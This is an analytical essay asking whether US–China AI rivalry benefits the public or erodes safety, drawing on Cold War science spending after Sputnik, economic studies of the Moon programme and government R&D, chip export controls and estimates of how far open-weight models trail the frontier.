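# Does great-power rivalry over AI benefit the public or erode safety?

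## What is claimed about the US–China AI rivalry, and how can it be tested?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat it as a source of military strength, economic growth and prestige, and politicians and journalists in both countries often call its development a race. Strictly speaking, a race is a contest in which much of the reward comes from being first or ahead, so speed itself is valuable. The AI contest is part of a wider great-power rivalry, a sustained competition between the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage.

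Some people expect the US–China AI rivalry to benefit the public, because a government that fears a rival spends money on laboratories, universities and schools. Others expect it to make AI more dangerous, because people in a hurry test less and states that distrust each other find it hard to agree on limits. Both could be right, since the same programme can train a generation of scientists and involve risks that nobody would accept in calmer times.

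### The benefit claim and its Cold War model

Much of the hope that AI rivalry will benefit the public rests on the Cold War, the confrontation between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies. In *The New Cold War*, the historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis date it from 1945–47 to 1989–91. Its best-known scare came in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, while the United States was still trying to launch its own. In *Will America Squander Its New Sputnik Moment?*, written in 2022 for the Washington think tank CSIS, Walter Copan and Andrei Iancu write that the American government then increased its research effort, American astronauts reached the moon in 1969, and success in space came to symbolize the superiority of capitalist democracy over communism.

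According to the benefit claim, a rival's success frightens a government, the government pays for science and education, and the results reach everyone. The last step depends on spillover, a benefit of research that reaches people or firms who neither paid for it nor carried it out. On this account, the fear can do good even if it is exaggerated. In *China Has Overtaken America*, the economist Paul Krugman considers the American panic over Sputnik overblown, since the Soviet economy later proved far weaker than many had believed. But he calls the panic's effects "salutary" because the United States poured resources into science and higher education.

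Hal Brands's 2020 newspaper column, *The Upside of a New Cold War With China*, gives the fullest version of the argument that rivalry benefits the public. Brands writes that after Sputnik, federal money went to science and engineering, and also to language training, area studies and social science. By 1961, 77 of the 90 academic departments at the University of Wisconsin took part in federally funded programmes. Brands credits the Cold War with contributing to the interstate highways, semiconductors and the internet, and writes, "No Cold War, no Silicon Valley." Brands also argues from regime competition, in which rival political systems try to show people at home and abroad that they offer a better life. Racial segregation damaged the United States in the eyes of the countries it was courting, which gave presidents a foreign-policy reason to act against it. Brands acknowledges harms, including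 the careers ruined and liberties curtailed by McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, but judges that the rivalry improved the country overall.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones using far less computing power than people had thought necessary. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Chuck Schumer called the release a "wakeup call", warned the Senate that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and asked both parties to make the investments needed to win. Tim Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, compared the release to Sputnik before a House committee and urged federal action on research, energy and talent.

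These appeals are for money, and they are much vaguer about how the public would benefit. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Senator Mark Kelly (2026) writes that the finish line "must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". A plan from the Office of Senator Kelly ties leadership in AI to a strong middle class and a world-class educational system. Kelly is describing what the race should deliver, and whether it will do so is disputed.

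Another version of the benefit claim does not depend on governments being frightened. In CounterPunch's *Is Chinese AI the Remedy to Inequality?* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that Chinese companies, which sell AI at a fifth or a tenth of American prices or less, will stop American companies from keeping the gains for themselves. His precedent is the personal computer, which was enormously useful, but competition forced prices down and its makers never grew as rich as today's chip companies. The mechanism is plausible, but it relies on commercial competition, which two friendly countries could also have. Political rivalry may even weaken that competition if governments keep out the other side's cheap products.

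### The claim that losing would be worse

Many politicians defend the race on the more modest grounds that a Chinese victory would harm the public more than racing would. We can call this the lesser-evil claim. Mike Elgan (2026) collects several examples in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and Senator Chris Coons warned of stronger Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

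The lesser-evil claim compares racing with losing, while the benefit claim compares a world with the rivalry to a world without it. One can therefore accept the first and reject the second, just as a household may be right to buy a burglar alarm even though it would be better off on a street without burglars.

The weak point of the lesser-evil claim is the word "losing". In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks in which capability China would lead, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a better test score becomes military domination when drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Jacob Sweet's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), expects being first to matter only in some areas. Elgan doubts that any lead can last, because advances soon spread across borders through copying, theft and the movement of people.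 A very large lead also carries a danger. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to a decisive advance might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before it was too late.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that both countries slow down together. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, considers this and rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", still higher than for military norms, state surveillance or genetic engineering. It concludes that the race is already under way and that no better alternative is feasible. The lesser-evil claim therefore depends largely on a judgement about whether the two governments could keep an agreement.

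### The safety claim

The claim that rivalry erodes safety has two parts. The first is that a race gives competitors a reason to reduce their safety margin, which is the testing, time and spare protection between a dangerous technology's normal operation and a serious accident. Testing takes weeks or months, during which a rival may pull ahead, so each competitor has a reason to test less than it would if it were working alone. The second is that two governments might both prefer to go slower and still fail to do so, because each would have to rely on the other's word. An agreement between them needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying, and hostile states are reluctant to allow such checks.

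CNAS accepts much of this reasoning, although it wants the United States to race. It expects near-equal capabilities, with an uncooperative China, to set off "a race to the bottom" in norms, and it proposes a larger American lead as the remedy. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, using a model from game theory called the stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a rabbit alone, but hunters can catch the stag only by cooperating. Each does best to cooperate if everyone expects cooperation, and to go after a rabbit if everyone expects desertion. Both patterns are stable, and they differ in whether the hunters trust each other. For Babic and Wong, the stag includes preventing shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. But the model fits only if neither side expects to gain more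 from winning alone than from cooperating, and people who believe that the first country to build a very powerful AI will dominate the rest expect to gain more from winning alone.

Some critics object to the talk of a US–China AI race. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications along with official and think-tank documents. The critics they found argue that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, weakens the case for regulation and makes international cooperation harder. These critics also cite the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", supposed Soviet advantages that American officials planned around during the Cold War but that turned out not to exist. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes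 an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite both as proof of the race. This means a threat can affect policy without being as large as people say, though it doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary. Krugman made a similar observation about Sputnik, but described the opposite effect.

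### Who is competing, and how close they are

The competitors are mostly companies. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Each also competes with companies in its own country, which makes it harder to identify the effects of the international rivalry.

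A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model is released.

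Strictly, this compares open models with closed ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap between the two countries would be smaller if China had a closed model better than Kimi, and could be larger if unreleased models in American laboratories were counted, as Raschka notes.

Other estimates depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag may reach nine months.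 The gap is therefore probably between three and ten months. If it is three months, a leading American company that spent three more months on testing could lose its whole lead if Chinese companies kept their pace.

### What export controls do

The American government tries to widen the gap with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival state. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, such as those made by the American company Nvidia, so a country that cannot buy the best chips needs more time, money or ingenuity to get the same result. The limits have changed repeatedly. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to sell legally in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export the more powerful H200 there, for a 25% fee on all sales.

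In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chip exports again. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

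Whether the controls work is disputed, and Liu and Widder show that both sides cite DeepSeek's success. A House committee took it as a sign that the controls leaked and should be tighter, while Chinese state media took it as a sign that they had failed and had pushed Chinese firms to innovate. Both readings rest on a guess about how well DeepSeek would have done with unrestricted access to chips, which nobody observed.

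### The counterfactual problem

The same difficulty affects every claim about what rivalry causes. The effect of the rivalry is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rivalry. For example, Brands points out that the great American advances against segregation came during the Cold War and that officials at the time cited Soviet propaganda as a reason for them. The American Conservative's *The U.S. Doesn’t Need Another Cold War to Improve Itself*, a reply to the column, objects that progress during the Cold War was not necessarily caused by it, and suggests that the country advanced in spite of the militarism of those years. Black Americans had been organising against segregation for decades before the Cold War. If they would eventually have won the same laws without it, the Cold War deserves credit only for how much sooner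 they won them, which might be ten years or no time at all.

Brands grants that the United States should undertake the reforms he now wants, such as more money for basic research, "in any event". His critic replies that the reforms then need no rivalry to justify them. The critic is right about justification, but the benefit claim is about what gets governments to act, and they often neglect things that are worth doing. Krugman gives reason to doubt that rivalry with China will spur the United States as rivalry with the Soviet Union did. He thinks China is a far more serious rival than the Soviet Union ever was, yet he sees the Trump administration cutting support for science, in what he calls a "reverse Sputnik moment".

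### What would count as evidence

If rivalry benefits the public, public spending should rise after an alarm by more than expected from earlier trends, and by more than in countries or fields that faced no rival. Records of officials who changed their votes or budgets because of the rival would also support the claim. The extra spending must also produce gains that would not have happened otherwise. Crowding out occurs when public spending draws scientists, money or materials away from other uses and so yields less than it seems to. For example, if a missile programme hires the engineers who would have designed medical scanners, counting only the programme's inventions overstates the gain. Finally, people outside the programmes must benefit measurably. The claim fails if the increases were already under way, if civilian research shrank to make room for them, or if countries without a great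 rival made the same advances at about the same time.

The lesser-evil claim is harder to test against history because it concerns a Chinese victory that has not occurred. Past cases can still show how long technological leads have lasted, what their holders did with them, and whether enemies have ever managed to restrain each other.

If rivalry erodes safety, people facing a rival should shorten tests or accept known dangers, and give the rival as their reason. Accident records from Cold War programmes can help test this, as can experiments in which researchers vary only the competition. The claim is harder to test on today's AI companies, because they would compete for customers and investors even if China built no AI. A rushed release is evidence that great-power rivalry erodes safety only if the foreign rival made it more rushed. Evidence on the other side would include governments that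 tightened safety rules because they feared a rival, and enemies that agreed on limits and found ways to verify them.

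## Did the Cold War raise public spending on science and education?

US public spending on science and education rose steeply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and politicians who call for a new "Sputnik moment" usually have that increase in mind. But much of that increase had begun before the launch. Federal research spending began to shrink as a share of the economy in the mid-1960s, about 25 years before the Cold War ended.

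### What Washington did after Sputnik

President Dwight Eisenhower did not want a crash programme. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, recounts that photographs from U-2 spy planes had convinced him that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead in long-range missiles. He could not publish the photographs without exposing the flights. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and a leading contender for his party's next presidential nomination, blamed Eisenhower's thrift for the Soviet success. Then the press obtained a report by the Gaither Committee, an official panel that wanted an extra $3–5 billion a year for defence, and Eisenhower conceded about $2 billion.

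In 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund high-risk research, and Congress created NASA to run a civilian space programme. NASA expanded greatly after President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing. Its budget rose almost 500% between 1961 and 1964 and peaked at nearly 4.5% of federal spending, according to CNAS's *Can America meet its next Sputnik moment?* (2021). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, dates from 1950. Its budget rose from $40 million to $134 million within a year of Sputnik, Columbia Magazine's *A Brief History of Science Funding* reports.

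The National Defense Education Act became law in September 1958. The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* puts its cost at more than $1 billion, which Congress spread over about four years. The money funded low-interest loans for college students, fellowships for graduate students, and grants to the states for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. This was roughly $250 million a year, about an eighth of the extra money for defence.

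The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships for the first year and 1,500 for each of the next three, or 5,500 in all. Each could last up to three years. In *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (1999), John Aubrey Douglass, a historian of universities, gives a figure of about 4,000 graduate students a year. He is probably counting everyone who held a fellowship at the same time, since the first three years' awards add up to 4,000.

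The loans mattered more in the long run. They were the federal government's first low-interest student loans, and *Divided by Loyalty* (Maher, 2017) treats them as the precedent for the larger loan programme of 1965. Borrowers had to affirm their loyalty to the government, and 32 colleges refused to take part or withdrew in the first four years. By 1964 Congress was authorising $135 million a year for the loans, and that year it voted to raise this to $195 million by 1968, according to *NDEA extension* (Physics Today, 1964).

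Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) concluded in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, a review for the White House, that the Act helped students from a wider range of incomes attend and finish college. They also found that the provisions they studied contributed to "general upward trends". This finding is cautious because, given a rising trend, many of the same students would have gone to college without the Act.

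### How much did research spending rise?

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal office, has the longest consistent record of research and development (R&D). Its *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) gives federal R&D spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). A table in the 2006 federal budget, *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, gives it as a share of all federal spending and separates defence R&D from other R&D.

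| Year | Federally funded R&D, % of GDP (NCSES) | R&D, % of federal spending (*Summary of Outlays*) | Defence, % of federal R&D (*Summary of Outlays*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 84 |
| 1957 | 1.31 | 3.5 | 79 |
| 1959 | 1.57 | 6.9 | 84 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 11.6 | 57 |
| 1965 | 1.78 | 11.7 | 51 |
| 1970 | 1.40 | 7.7 | 53 |
| 1979 | 1.04 | 5.2 | 46 |
| 1987 | 1.21 | 5.3 | 70 |
| 1991 | 0.99 | 4.7 | 61 |

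Federal research spending rose by 1.15 percentage points of GDP between 1953 and its peak in 1964. Just over half of that rise had happened by 1957, and the Soviet Union did not launch Sputnik until October of that year.

The budget table may overstate Sputnik's effect on research spending. Spending doubles in the table between fiscal years 1958 and 1959, but NCSES's figures show no such jump. For 1957, they imply about $6.2 billion of federal research, compared with $2.7 billion in the table. The table probably omits a good deal of military research before 1959, so part of the doubling may reflect a change in accounting.

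A third record supports the view that spending was already rising fast before Sputnik and that the launch kept it rising. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development* lists the sums that agencies committed each fiscal year. These commitments rose by 92% between fiscal 1955 and fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch, and by another 70% over the next two years. Commitments for basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in view, doubled in the first period and grew by 78% in the second.

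But the earlier boom was also a product of the Cold War. US spending on missiles rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*. Even if Sputnik caused only half of the rise, we can still attribute most of it to the rivalry. This matters for anyone who hopes that one alarming Chinese success will lead to much more public spending, because the American government had been arming against the Soviet Union for years before Sputnik.

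Federal research spending grew much faster than the economy, so economic growth can't explain the rise. A general increase in research spending can't explain it either, because business-funded research rose only from 0.73% to 0.86% of GDP between 1957 and 1964.

After 1960, federal research spending grew mainly outside defence. Defence research stayed at around $7 billion a year from 1961 to 1965, while other federal research rose from $1.9 billion to $6.8 billion. Much of the new money went to space. By Douglass's figures, NASA spent $790 million on basic research in 1965, more than the Department of Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission and the health and education department combined.

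### Federal money for universities

Federal support for academic research rose from $254 million in 1958 to $1.65 billion in 1970, according to the spending universities reported in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. That brought it to about six and a half times its 1958 level, or nearly five times after inflation. Accounts of the period often pair the 1958 figure with $1.45 billion for 1970, which understates the growth. The $1.45 billion seems to come from a different record, since it matches what federal agencies reported committing in NCSES's *Federal obligations for science and engineering to universities and colleges*.

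Federal support for university research was already growing by about 12% a year between the surveys of 1954 and 1958, so some of the later increase would probably have happened anyway. At that pace, support would have reached about $640 million in 1966 and $1.0 billion in 1970. It actually reached $1.26 billion in 1966, at the height of the boom, and $1.65 billion in 1970, which was nearly twice the old trend in the first case and some 60% above it in the second. This comparison probably understates the effect of Sputnik and the Moon race, because few budgets grow by 12% a year for 16 years without some new push.

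The baby boom, the surge in births after the Second World War, does not explain the timing of the growth in federal research money for universities well. That money grew by about 24% a year in the six years before the boom's first children reached college age, in about 1964, and by about 10% a year in the six years after. The boom better explains crowded classrooms and the demand for student loans.

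### Plans that were waiting for a crisis

Few of the ideas behind the education law were new. In 1947 a presidential commission had proposed that a third of young Americans graduate from a four-year college, as Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* recalls. School reform had been under discussion for most of a decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007). But in 1956 Congress rejected or shelved some 50 bills for student loans and scholarships, because many members thought higher education was the states' responsibility. Douglass reports that after Sputnik, Congresswoman Martha Griffiths told a meeting of public universities that Congress had repeatedly turned down aid to education and would now take it up among its first business.

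Even the emphasis on science had a domestic origin. Eisenhower had wanted federal money to build classrooms for the baby boom, but amendments about racial desegregation had held up his proposals for two years. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to try something that could pass. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, Eisenhower suggested a plan to improve the teaching of mathematics and science. The satellite went up before Folsom could present the plan to the cabinet.

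The crisis therefore got a law through Congress that had little chance of passing in 1956. It also favoured the parts of education that people could connect with defence, while the classroom shortage, the administration's first worry, had no such connection. Afterwards Eisenhower mainly wanted to stop Congress from going too far.

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whose work the same chapter discusses, argues that most Americans did not panic during the crisis. In his account, politicians and journalists created the alarm, and defence companies and scientists who wanted government money joined in. If Mieczkowski is right, the effect depended on both a Soviet success and an opposition party that could use it. Parties would have competed without the Soviet Union, but it is hard to think of another issue that would have led them to provide so much money for physics.

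### Why the money shrank while the rivalry went on

Federal research spending peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, although people often date the decline from the Moon landing in 1969. By then it had already fallen to 1.50%. Between 1965 and 1970 the federal budget grew by about two-thirds, while research spending grew by less than a tenth, which was less than inflation.

One reason is that the Moon programme had an end. NASA had to design and build its rockets before it could fly them, so it needed less money as the goal came closer. Congress was also looking for savings. In the late 1960s it cut the NSF's projects by 19%, though it barely cut NASA's research funds. Time reported that university officials described the NSF cut as "desperate" and even "disastrous". Douglass blames the further reductions of the 1970s on recession and on the budgets that followed the war in Vietnam. That war was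 part of the Cold War, so the rivalry that had expanded research in 1960 was by then also limiting the money available for it.

Between 1964 and 1975, federal research spending fell by about 40% as a share of GDP, but by only about 15% after adjusting for inflation with the price index in NCSES's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*. Economic growth accounts for most of the difference.

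Federal commitments to universities for science fellowships and training grants fell from $447 million in 1967 to $175 million in 1976, according to NCSES, a cut of more than three-quarters after inflation. Commitments for university research rose slightly in real terms over the same years. In 1958 the government had called the supply of scientists a matter of national survival, but within 20 years it had largely stopped treating it as one, even though the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued.

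The rivalry eased in the 1970s, when the two powers spent much of the decade negotiating. That explains some of the later decline in federal research as a share of GDP, but the share had already fallen by a quarter between 1964 and 1970. The link between rivalry and spending is clearer in the 1980s, when relations worsened and federal research recovered to 1.21% of GDP. But nearly all the growth was military. In the budget table, defence research rose by about 74% after inflation between 1981 and 1987 while other federal research fell by about a quarter, so the renewed rivalry had no obvious benefit for civilian science.

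After the Soviet Union collapsed, public spending on defence research fell by about 9% after inflation from 1991 to 2000, while spending on civilian research rose by about 14%. The Science History Institute's *Sputnik Fever* says the collapse removed a major political reason to fund science education and research, but the budgets are consistent with this only for defence. By then, civilian research had supporters who backed it without a Soviet threat, even if many of its institutions owed their start or their size to that threat.

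### Evidence from other countries

The American record is a single case, so one can always find another cause for it. Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, looked for the pattern across countries, using 150 years of data from Europe and data from a much larger group of countries after the Second World War. They found that governments facing military threats invested more in education. Democracies invested less overall than other states, but they responded more strongly to a threat.

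A third factor could explain both rivalry and investment in education. A state that taxes efficiently and keeps good records is better at both fighting neighbours and running schools, whether or not it feels threatened. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Persson and Rouzet, 2012), an earlier version of the work, addressed this by looking for changes in rivalry that were unrelated to a country's schools. It used commodity prices and rivalries elsewhere in the country's neighbourhood, and still found a link with education. Neither source is perfect. For instance, a rise in the price of copper may make conflict more likely, but it also gives a copper exporter's government more money, which it could spend on schools even without a rival. The 2019 version is more cautious and describes threats and investment as going together.

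The finding about democracies fits the record of Congress, which refused student aid in peacetime and voted for it after a scare. But the historical cases that prompted the study were expansions of primary schooling, often in countries where many children had none, and the United States had passed that stage long before 1957. The study makes it more believable that fear of an enemy can move a government to spend on education, though it provides little evidence of how much a rich country with universal primary schooling will add.

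The Soviet Union gave science very high priority, and many American educators envied this. Douglass quotes several who admired the pay and standing of Soviet scientists and science teachers, though they were also asking for more money for American colleges. The rivalry gave the Soviets the world's most powerful rocket, the R-7, which launched Sputnik, but not a comparable electronics industry. Soviet engineers needed such a powerful rocket partly because they had not learned to make instruments small or alloys light. Their missile guidance also lagged behind American guidance.

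Soviet consumers gave up more for the contest than American ones because their economy was smaller. Matching American weapons took a larger share of its output and left less for housing, food and household goods. Eisenhower saw this difference when he turned down most of the Gaither Committee's programme, telling his advisers that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt all of it, whatever it did to the people. He worried that spending on that scale would force the American government to impose economic controls like those he had removed when he took office.

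## Did Cold War research spending benefit people outside the programmes?

Money for rockets benefits the engineers who build them, but it benefits other people only through spillovers, such as a method that other firms can copy or a cheaper product. Economists' estimates of the spillovers from the Moon programme, Second World War research and American public research as a whole range from almost nothing to returns of more than 100% a year. Much of this variation is probably due to the kind of research the government bought. Some of it is due to the methods, because comparing counties can't detect a benefit that reached every county.

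### Using Soviet technology to measure the effect of the Moon race

The Moon programme was a response to Soviet successes, and at its peak it cost over 0.7% of GDP a year. The number of people working for NASA and its contractors rose from about 41,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. That makes it a promising test of the benefit claim, but we can't measure its effect by checking whether places with NASA contracts prospered. NASA was in a hurry, so it hired firms that were already good at the work, and those firms might have prospered anyway.

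*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) avoids this problem by using declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology from the Cold War, a method explained in the article's 2023 draft. The assessments show which technologies a country needed for spaceflight if it could not draw on American industry. NASA's own choices would have been a misleading guide, because NASA had reason to prefer technologies that American firms were good at. Soviet engineers did not, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not trade or share knowledge in this field.

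Kantor and Whalley compared the wording of the assessments written after 1958 with that of American patents from before 1958. They counted how often scientific terms such as "missiles" and "satellites" appeared in each document, and gave a patent and an assessment a high score if the terms appeared in similar proportions in both. They then combined the patents' scores for each industry in each county. If a county's electronics inventors had patented devices like those the Soviet Union later used in space, its electronics industry scored highly, which meant it stood to gain from the space race even before the race was announced.

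The next step was to compare growth. Suppose that after 1958 electronics grew by 60% in high-scoring counties and by 20% in low-scoring ones. Part of this 40-point gap might exist because inventive places generally grow faster. Suppose also that food processing, from which NASA bought very little, grew 5 points faster in counties where its own score was high. Subtracting those 5 points leaves 35, which we can attribute to the space race. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares periods, places and industries.

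Kantor and Whalley applied it to 19 industries in 86 urban counties, using manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992. They counted transport equipment and electronics as the space industries because these received almost 90% of NASA's contract money in manufacturing. The high-scoring space industries had not been growing unusually fast before 1958. Allowing for military contracts and local workers' skills made little difference to the results. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing what would have happened without the Moon race.

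### What the Moon money did

The contractors grew a great deal. The table shows the draft's estimates of the extra growth in high-scoring space industries, converted from logarithms to percentages. Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of its parts and materials, and productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

| Effect on high-scoring space industries | During the race (to 1972) | Afterwards (1973–1992) |
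|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital (buildings and machines) | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4% (not distinguishable from zero) | −2% (not distinguishable from zero) |

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article, Kantor puts the growth at 35 to 50%. The firms made more because they had more workers and machines. If work for NASA had taught them better methods, their output should have risen faster than their inputs, but it had not done so even by 1992. Other industries in the same counties did not grow faster either, and neither did industries in neighbouring counties.

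Kantor and Whalley summarise the effect as a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending, and their published figure is about 0.3. If NASA spent $100 million with contractors in an area, output there rose by about $30 million. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the multiplier for ordinary government spending at 0.6 to 0.8, so the same sum spent on other things would have added $60–80 million.

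The $30 million includes the contractors' work on the spacecraft. Some of the other $70 million probably paid for parts made elsewhere, and some for engineers and machines that would otherwise have been making something else.

The draft put the multiplier at 1.6, or $160 million of output for each $100 million spent, and concluded that Moon money did about as much for the economy as other public spending. Part of the difference may come from how output was measured. The draft scaled value added up to total sales, which include parts and materials bought from other firms. Without that step, its figures give a multiplier close to the published one. Value added averaged $72 million in 1958, so a rise of 0.35 (in logarithms) is about $25 million, against $80 million of extra NASA spending. The draft also reported a 77% return on the Moon money, but it calculated this from the same output estimates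 as the higher multiplier, so the return is not safe to quote beside the lower one.

In the published article, Kantor and Whalley conclude that the programme had "only modest economic effects" on the space industries, both locally and nationally. Inventors moved towards the counties that NASA favoured, which could have meant losses for other counties, but Kantor and Whalley found that these moves were too small to make the national effect differ much from the local one.

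Kantor's explanation is that the engineers "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". The programme sped up the development of those ideas without adding much new knowledge. The economist Robert Fogel had already doubted in 1966 that research for such a mission would yield much of commercial use, and space scientists surveyed soon after the landings described NASA's contribution to technology as mostly incremental. Whalley adds that we should judge the programme mainly by how much we value sending people to the Moon and bringing them back. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the race paid for itself through other industries.

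The method misses some benefits. It can't detect gains that reached all counties equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites. This could matter a lot, because Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan found that just under half of the spillovers from Department of Energy research grants stayed local. The productivity measure also relies on firms' revenue, so a chip maker that halves its costs and then halves its prices may look no more productive, although its customers are much better off. The estimates also leave out NASA's own laboratories and the universities it paid, where more of the research was basic, though universities made up only 1.7% of NASA's total workforce in 1965.

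### Research for the Second World War

War research seems to have had longer-lasting effects. In an interview listed in Chartable's *The roots of US innovation clusters*, the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat explain how American research during the Second World War jump-started centres of innovation across the country, including Route 128, the highway around Boston that became lined with technology companies. Their work suggests that wartime research can change where people invent things for decades after the war ends.

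It also qualifies Brands's claim that Silicon Valley owes its existence to the Cold War. American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy* describes the area at the end of the Second World War as orchard country with a small technology sector around Stanford University. The Cold War may well have turned it into Silicon Valley. But if wartime research had already started similar centres elsewhere, the Cold War accounts for only part of the country's later lead.

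The wartime programme had some advantages over Apollo. It supported work on many problems, from radar to penicillin, and many of the results had obvious civilian uses. The federal government had previously paid for little research in universities and companies, so there may also have been more easy gains to make. Still, a thriving cluster is weaker evidence of public benefit than higher productivity, because a wartime laboratory that attracts inventors from Ohio to Boston gives Boston a cluster but may benefit the country much less.

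Something similar seems to have happened in the Soviet Union, which built "science cities" for space and military research. These cities are more productive and innovative today than comparable places, according to work by Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia cited in Kantor and Whalley's draft. That is a lasting benefit for their residents, but it doesn't show what Soviet citizens would have gained if the government had put the same scientists to work on housing or consumer goods.

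### Civilian and defence research compared

Measuring benefits that spread across the whole country requires studying the whole economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens did this for American public research in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), and revised their estimates in December 2025. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved between 1947 and 2019 for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF. They identified 257 large changes in these budgets and read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each one.

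They then set aside 46 changes that Congress had made because of the state of the economy. A recession can affect both research budgets and later productivity, so including those changes might have led them to attribute the recession's effects to research. They kept changes that Congress made for other reasons, including Sputnik. They followed productivity in American business for 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, private research and military spending.

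Civilian research raised productivity, but slowly. When a budget increase added 1% to the government's research capital (the stock of knowledge built up by past spending), business productivity changed little for several years. After 8 to 15 years, it was about 0.2% higher. Patents, technical books and new doctorates in science and engineering had also increased by then.

Some of this gain came indirectly, because states and cities built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after the research increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the research itself raised productivity by about 0.11% for each 1% added to the stock of research. That is a large return because the stock averages only 6.6% of GDP. In an economy producing $1 trillion a year, the stock would be $66 billion, and adding 1% to it would cost $660 million. If business accounted for the whole economy, a 0.11% gain would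 be worth $1.1 billion a year, or about $1.70 a year for each dollar added. Fieldhouse and Mertens themselves calculate returns of 140 to 210%, and they credit civilian public research with at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

For defence research they found no such gain. Productivity rose somewhat between two and eight years after an increase in defence research spending, then fell back. Their estimate of the long-run effect is slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out either a large loss or a small gain.

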